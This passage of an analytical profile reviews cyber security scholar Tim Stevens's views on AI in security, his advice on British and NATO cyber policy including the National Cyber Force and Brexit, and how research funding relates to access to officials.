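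The list is therefore NATO's rather than his own, which makes sense for an audience of reserve officers. His closing slide mentions "policy lag", and NATO's revised strategy shows some of the pressure behind it. There, NATO restates the six principles and also calls it vital to use technologies such as generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible.

AI researchers usually use "AI safety" in a broader sense that includes alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended. Many also include the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Stevens has made no known public statement on either. He studies how analysts, companies and armed forces use AI in security practice and who is responsible for the results. His profile at King's College London lists his research interests as cyber security, cyberwarfare, cyber risk, international political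 sociology, and science and technology studies.

### AI hacking in 2026

On 7 April 2026, about four months after the keynote, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also combined several flaws into longer attacks and, in testing, developed working exploits 72.4% of the time. According to a RUSI commentary, the model also carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave selected companies access so they could repair their systems first.

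CSIS warned against preparing only for fully automatic attacks, because most attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply. In the 2025–26 breach of nine Mexican government agencies, one person directed every stage, using commercial AI tools to survey hundreds of servers and refine the attack. Anthropic had already disclosed an exception in November 2025, an espionage campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which an AI agent reportedly carried out most of the operation.

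Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view in its annual review on 3 November 2026. It judged AI-powered malicious software "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. According to *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026), it expected attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale up existing techniques, rather than hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. He gave the recent example of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, according to *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026). The NCSC had sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about them. Researchers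 had used AI to help find the flaws, according to *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (ABC News, 2026).

Stevens seems to have made no public comment on Mythos or on the NCSC's warning, so any comparison with his earlier views is made by others. In the PoliticsHome article *Mythos And AI Hacking*, Vickers (2026) quoted Joyce Hakmeh of Chatham House and three other specialists, but not Stevens.

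His division of labour between people and machines has dated most. In the European Science-Media Hub interview he said that people reason and machines calculate, and that people usually delegated "the tedium of large-scale data processing". Mythos, working alone, found an unknown flaw in an operating system and built a working attack on it, which is expert work. In 2020 Stevens had mentioned learning algorithms that find weaknesses and help to exploit them, but he gave far more space to detection. Even in November 2025 his slides had "AI-generated threats?" with a question mark, though they listed automated exploitation as a threat without one. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University, whom the Hub also interviewed in 2021, came closer when he predicted that malicious software with AI built in would analyse its targets and spread much faster. He compared the change to moving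 from hot air balloons to jet planes.

Stevens was right that signatures would not be enough, but malicious software that keeps changing was only part of the reason. CSIS cites a finding that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software. Many intruders log in with stolen passwords, which leaves no malicious file for a scanner to match. Defenders then have to look for odd behaviour by apparently legitimate users, and it is hard to decide what is normal.

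His prediction that defenders would let software respond by itself has also held up well. The British government has put £60 million into the first phase of a national Cyber Shield, which O'Sullivan describes as AI agents that detect and respond to threats on their own. Another £40 million will pay for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with uncontrolled AI bots, according to Poireault. It would be better to decide before the government's agents are running who will be accountable if one cuts off a hospital by mistake.

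Neither event contradicts his view that people make the strategic decisions. Mythos was very good at breaking into systems, but that is a different task from deciding whether to accuse Russia or China of a break-in. Ministers may still make that decision, but AI can leave them with less evidence for it. Investigators often identify a group by its coding habits or its mistakes in a foreign language, and CSIS points out that using AI to write code and messages can remove both.

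## Advice on British and NATO cyber policy, 2019 to 2026

### Leaving the European Union

In *Brexit and Cyber Security* (2019), written while Britain was preparing to leave the European Union, Stevens and Kevin O'Brien examined how Brexit would affect cyber security on both sides. They saw reasons to be positive about existing cooperation but expected Brexit to damage the policing of cybercrime and the sharing of threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). They expected the most damage if Britain left without a deal.

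Policing would suffer because Britain used its EU membership to pursue criminals across borders. A fraudster who empties bank accounts in Leeds may live in one EU country and rent servers in another. As a member, Britain could search EU police databases, help run the EU's police agency Europol, and have suspects arrested abroad under the European Arrest Warrant.

In *Britain, cybersecurity and the world* (2020), Stevens wrote that later talks in London and Brussels had shown that these concerns were justified. He returned to the subject in *Brexit and Beyond* (2021), after Britain and the EU had signed a trade agreement. British police were about to lose much of their access to EU databases. Britain had also given up its seat on Europol's management board and its place in ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. He quoted the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, who expected cooperation to become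 "clunkier, clumsier and more expensive".

Threat intelligence was less affected, since Britain could still exchange it through the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and through wider groups that include European agencies. The two sides also agreed on rules for sharing classified information. Stevens concluded that Brexit would make both sides less effective but would not irrevocably damage either. The 2019 forecast was therefore more accurate about policing than about intelligence, though his evidence was about lost access and he gave no figures for crimes that went unsolved as a result. He also reported that the government had "no ask" in the cyber security part of the negotiations, so the 2019 warning seems to have had little influence on it.

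### The National Cyber Force

The National Cyber Force (NCF) is the British body for cyber effects operations. The government created it in 2020 from parts of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, with some specialists from the Secret Intelligence Service and from Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said it would act against hostile states, terrorists and serious organised criminals, and planned for it to have 3,000 staff by 2030. It was less clear which of these targets had priority.

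Stevens took up that question with Joe Devanny, Andrew Dwyer and Amy Ertan in *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (2021). Devanny, who teaches national security studies in War Studies, has often written with Stevens on British cyber policy. The four thought the NCF could not do everything equally well. They wanted most of its operations to be persistent, low-level work against the systems that hostile states and criminal groups use for attacks, together with support for the armed forces. They considered this a better use of the NCF than targeting other countries' critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

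Their reasoning was partly ethical. A government that tries to coerce another by threatening its power supply puts civilians at risk, and a United Nations group of experts had agreed in 2015 that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure. British officials had said more about when offensive operations would be lawful than about when they would be right. The authors also doubted that such threats would work, because they thought it almost impossible to deter or coerce an adversary by cyber means alone.

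Much of their advice was about who should decide when GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence disagreed. GCHQ, which puts intelligence first, and the ministry, which puts military needs first, had argued for years over authority for particular operations. For example, the army might want to disable a server that carries a hostile group's messages while GCHQ is reading them. Disabling it may protect soldiers, but GCHQ would lose the intelligence. Devanny and colleagues wanted ministers to settle such disputes according to national priorities, and warned against giving a department control because it contributed more of the budget.

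They recommended a group of ministers under a senior chair, and a deputy National Security Adviser solely for cyber strategy, similar to a post the White House had created that January. They also wanted the government to assess continuously whether the NCF was effective, with oversight from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. They worried that the NCF might lose experienced staff because its headquarters was planned for the north of England, or that the site might turn out to be a "Potemkin office" for visiting ministers. They ranked offensive capability below cyber security at home, and Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, endorsed that ranking in his foreword.

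The advice on organisation is better supported than the advice on missions. The authors could trace the rivalry between departments from public sources, but they had very little evidence of what British operations had achieved, because the government keeps most of it secret. They called their preferred mix of missions "arguably the best (and least controversial)" use of the NCF, but an operation may be uncontroversial because it achieves little.

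### NATO and digital espionage

Britain has promised to make its cyber capabilities available to NATO, and the 2021 report examined how hard it might be for allies to work together. The American policy of persistent engagement blurs the line between attack and defence, while France separates the two clearly and Germany has constitutional reasons for caution. NATO has a formal mechanism for members to contribute cyber effects to its missions, but the report pointed out that politicians control the alliance and will not always defer to military doctrine.

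Stevens also co-edited *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030*, a volume on what NATO might face over the following decade. According to King's College London's *Security Studies academics advise NATO on cyber threats* (2021), thirty scholars and practitioners took part and the US Mission to NATO funded the project. His partners were William & Mary, an American university, and the NATO-accredited Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. The editors hoped to influence the Secretary-General's NATO 2030 initiative. One contributor, Joe Cheravitch, a doctoral student at King's, wrote about the constraints on Russia's cyber capacity.

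Most of what states do to each other's networks is spying, and diplomats who negotiate rules for cyberspace tend to avoid the subject. In *On the strategic consequences of digital espionage*, Devanny, Martin and Stevens (2021) asked how governments react when they discover that another state has spied on them. They argued that victims generally respond in proportion, and that the response depends on each state's power and their relationship. For instance, a small country that catches a powerful ally spying may complain only in private because it needs the ally's protection. But domestic politics pushes governments towards tougher measures to punish the spying state, and these can make the consequences worse.

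They illustrated this with three cases:

- In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance, including of allies.
- In the 2014 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, intruders took the records of millions of government employees and applicants.
- In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and entered American government departments.

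The United States was the spy in the first case and the victim in the other two. This allows a comparison of one powerful country in both positions, but provides little evidence about disputes between two weaker states.

### "Responsible cyber power"

On 4 April 2023 the NCF set out its principles publicly for the first time, in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. It committed to precise, accountable and calibrated operations. It also described a "doctrine of cognitive effect", which means using operations to change how adversaries see their situation and make decisions, as well as what their computers can do. For example, a criminal gang that no longer trusts its systems may spend its time checking them, even if they still work.

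Stevens was the first-named of six specialists who each wrote a short response later that month in RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’*. His was about deterrence, which can work by punishment (threatening retaliation) or by denial (making an attack unlikely to succeed). He agreed with the NCF that threats of cyber retaliation do not work, and thought that its constant disruption of adversaries amounted to deterrence by denial.

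The group broadly welcomed the document's openness. Erica Lonergan, an American specialist, thought it clearer than American strategy documents about what cyber operations are good for. She also found it frank about how long they take to prepare and how hard their effects are to measure. The historian Rory Cormac found the cognitive doctrine familiar, because British governments had run covert programmes to sow confusion and paranoia during the Cold War.

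Most of the criticism came from Stevens's co-authors. Lonergan said the doctrine relied on the untested assumption that fragile and ambiguous cyber operations could change an adversary's behaviour as intended. She also saw an unresolved conflict between keeping an operation deniable and sending the adversary a clear message. Dan Lomas, who studies intelligence, noted that the Intelligence and Security Committee had said little about the NCF, and asked what would happen when the foreign and defence secretaries disagreed. Pia Hüsch of RUSI questioned the promise to follow a "robust" legal framework, because many states reject Britain's view of sovereignty in cyberspace, which allows more operations than theirs. Devanny suggested that the NCF publish examples of its successes, as the National Crime Agency does.

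### Cyber statecraft

From September 2023 to February 2026, Stevens led a project on cyber statecraft with RUSI and the University of Bath. Cyber statecraft is a state's use of diplomatic, economic, technical and military means to pursue its aims in and through cyberspace. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Dstl funded the project with over £850,000, according to King's College London's *King's academics will support UK efforts to become a democratic cyber power* (2023).

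The project started from a dispute about who should run the internet. Britain and other liberal democracies want companies and civil society to share in its governance, while China and Russia want each state to control its own part. Many countries belong to neither camp. The University of Bath describes three strands of work: the theory and evaluation of cyber statecraft, competition for these "middle-ground" countries, and the role of private companies. Devanny led work on Brazil, India and South Africa. RUSI's *Cyber Statecraft in an Era of Systemic Competition* describes the think tank's own task as finding out how cyber security firms turn their capabilities into influence, and whether that helps or hinders governments. For example, a firm that publicly blames a foreign intelligence service for an attack may force a minister to comment before the minister is ready.

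King's College London's *Cyber Statecraft in an Age of Systemic Competition* lists eight recorded events and nine short videos, on subjects such as spyware, Chinese statecraft and whether India uses its cyber tools responsibly, but no summary of findings. Stevens had promised evidence of how Britain and other countries practise cyber statecraft, along with practical recommendations. The events and videos cover the project's three strands, but they do not provide a published answer to its main question of how Britain could practise cyber statecraft more effectively.

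### A British way of cyber operations

In 2026 Stevens, Jamie MacColl, Emma De Angelis and Pia Hüsch edited a RUSI collection, *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*. It came out of the UK Cyber Effects Network, which RUSI runs and the NCF funds. In their introduction, the editors say there is so little research on the British approach because Americans dominate the subject, funding is short, and researchers have almost no primary evidence about what the NCF does.

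The editors ask whether Britain's commitment to responsible operations puts it at a disadvantage, whether a country with limited resources can campaign as persistently as American strategists recommend, and how Britain could expand its capabilities in a conflict. They leave the answers to their contributors, but argue that the NCF would benefit from outside examination and that more debate within Britain would strengthen the country's position in developing international law and norms.

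Some contributors disagree about responsibility. Charl van der Walt and his co-authors argue that precision, accountability and calibration can make British operations more effective, provided officials stop applying them in a narrow technical way. Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos conclude that the commitment to responsibility may prevent effective campaigns in wartime. An NCF official writing as "DW" thinks the principles are still valuable but that Britain should reconsider some of them for the 2030s.

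Other chapters are about institutions. Neil Ashdown describes the British approach as pragmatic compromise, a classic "fudge", and prefers it to grand theory. Hüsch and Charles Coventry consider how companies might lawfully take part in operations, and favour carefully limited warrants over the American idea of letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers. In the conclusion, the former intelligence official Conrad Prince doubts that the NCF can be the government's only cyber effects organisation and suggests it become a centre of expertise for others. He also asks what the NCF is fundamentally for, a question close to one Stevens and his co-authors had asked five years earlier.

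### Hospitals, outside roles and the press

The Cyber Security Research Group's white paper on ransomware in the National Health Service recommends that hospital boards take direct responsibility for cyber risk, give their senior technology and security managers more authority, and share central services so that weaker trusts can reach a common standard. Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, welcomed the paper's attention to governance and culture. King's College London says that Monica Kello and Steve Hill presented the findings and does not mention Stevens among the speakers, so it is safer to attribute the paper to the Group than to him.

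Stevens is an Associate Fellow of RUSI, a visiting professor at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, and a Senior Fellow at Cnam, a higher education institution in Paris. He has also been Senior Academic Fellow at the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security, which supported the statecraft project.

Stevens often talks to journalists. In Forces News' *Cyber threat rising* (2026), written for a military audience, he explained that modern defence runs on digital systems, and "if it's cyber, it can be hacked". This leaves out how hard a particular system may be to attack. The article also reports that the Russian cyber onslaught many analysts expected against Ukraine never fully arrived, partly because Ukraine had prepared. Stevens said Russia's tolerance of criminal gangs serves the state's aims when their attacks make people elsewhere distrust digital networks.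 Asked what an enemy might do in a crisis, he said he would target civilian communications first, because a government that cannot reach its people soon loses their trust.

### Money and access

Several of the institutions Stevens studies have helped to pay for his research. The NCF funded the 2026 volume about its own approach, and an air vice-marshal from the NCF wrote the foreword. Dstl, which helped fund the statecraft project, is part of the Ministry of Defence and contributes specialists to the NCF. The 2021 report was more independent of these institutions because the Economic and Social Research Council funded it.

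The volume received money from the NCF, but RUSI put out an open call for papers, and several contributors question the NCF's principles or its role. The funding could still affect which questions people ask. In 2021 Stevens and his co-authors warned that the NCF might encourage the militarisation of cyberspace, while in 2026 he and his fellow editors asked more about how Britain could compete and expand. No chapter is mainly about parliamentary oversight, which Lomas had called the "elephant in the room" in 2023. The war in Ukraine could explain this change just as well as the funding does, and most of the people involved were different.

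Stevens had already taken part in a discussion of this kind of problem, *Cybersecurity and the politics of knowledge production* (2024), in which nine scholars considered their position between universities and governments. Fabio Cristiano and Xymena Kurowska wrote that researchers depend on officials for access, and that the field tends to value knowledge that governments can readily use. Myriam Dunn Cavelty of ETH Zurich described critical scholars' fear that officials will co-opt them, or that they will end up repeating the ideas they meant to criticise.

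Stevens wrote about time, as he had in his doctorate. He argued that histories of cyber security built around famous incidents, such as Stuxnet and the attacks on Estonia, obscure everyday practice, and that scholars should ask whose purposes such timelines serve. He did not discuss his own funding, but the argument applies to the statecraft project, which started from the international section of the government's 2022 cyber strategy and therefore from the government's priorities.

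Keeping away from officials also has drawbacks. Dunn Cavelty recalled that early researchers studied speeches and parliamentary hearings because that was the material available to them, and that Stuxnet and the Snowden disclosures then revealed how much states had been doing in secret. She concluded that scholars should engage with officials and try to shape the terms of that engagement. Dennis Broeders of Leiden University advised the Dutch delegation during United Nations talks on cyberspace between 2019 and 2021. He could not cite what he heard because it was confidential, but he learned how much disagreement can lie behind an agreed text.

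Broeders's experience fairly sums up the trade-off, in which the scholar understands more but readers have to take some of it on trust. Public evidence about the NCF is so scarce that this is probably worth accepting, as long as the funding is declared, as it is in the RUSI volume, and researchers with other funding work on the same questions.

### Influence on policy

In 2020 Stevens wrote that he hoped to shape cyber security policy and practice at home and abroad. There is little public evidence that he has changed a government decision. The 2021 report recommended that the government be open about the NCF's purpose, and two years later the NCF published its principles. The report also expressed scepticism about deterrence, and the government admitted in its 2022 strategy that its approach had not fundamentally changed attackers' calculations. But many other specialists held the same views,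 and officials could also have learned from their own operations.

His contacts with officials do not show that his advice changed policy either. In *What does Britain's new Cyber Force mean for the future*, Devanny and Dwyer (2021) announced a discussion of the report with Marcus Willett, a former deputy head of GCHQ, but this shows only that a well-informed person was willing to discuss it. The NCF's funding and foreword show that it wanted outside research, but not that it changed a rule or an operation because of what it read.

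His influence on other researchers is easier to trace. Ashdown cites both the 2021 report and *What Will Britain’s New Cyber Force Actually Do?* (2021), an article by Devanny and Stevens for an American website, as notable exceptions in a mostly American literature. The introduction to the 2026 volume also cites the report, but Stevens co-wrote that introduction.
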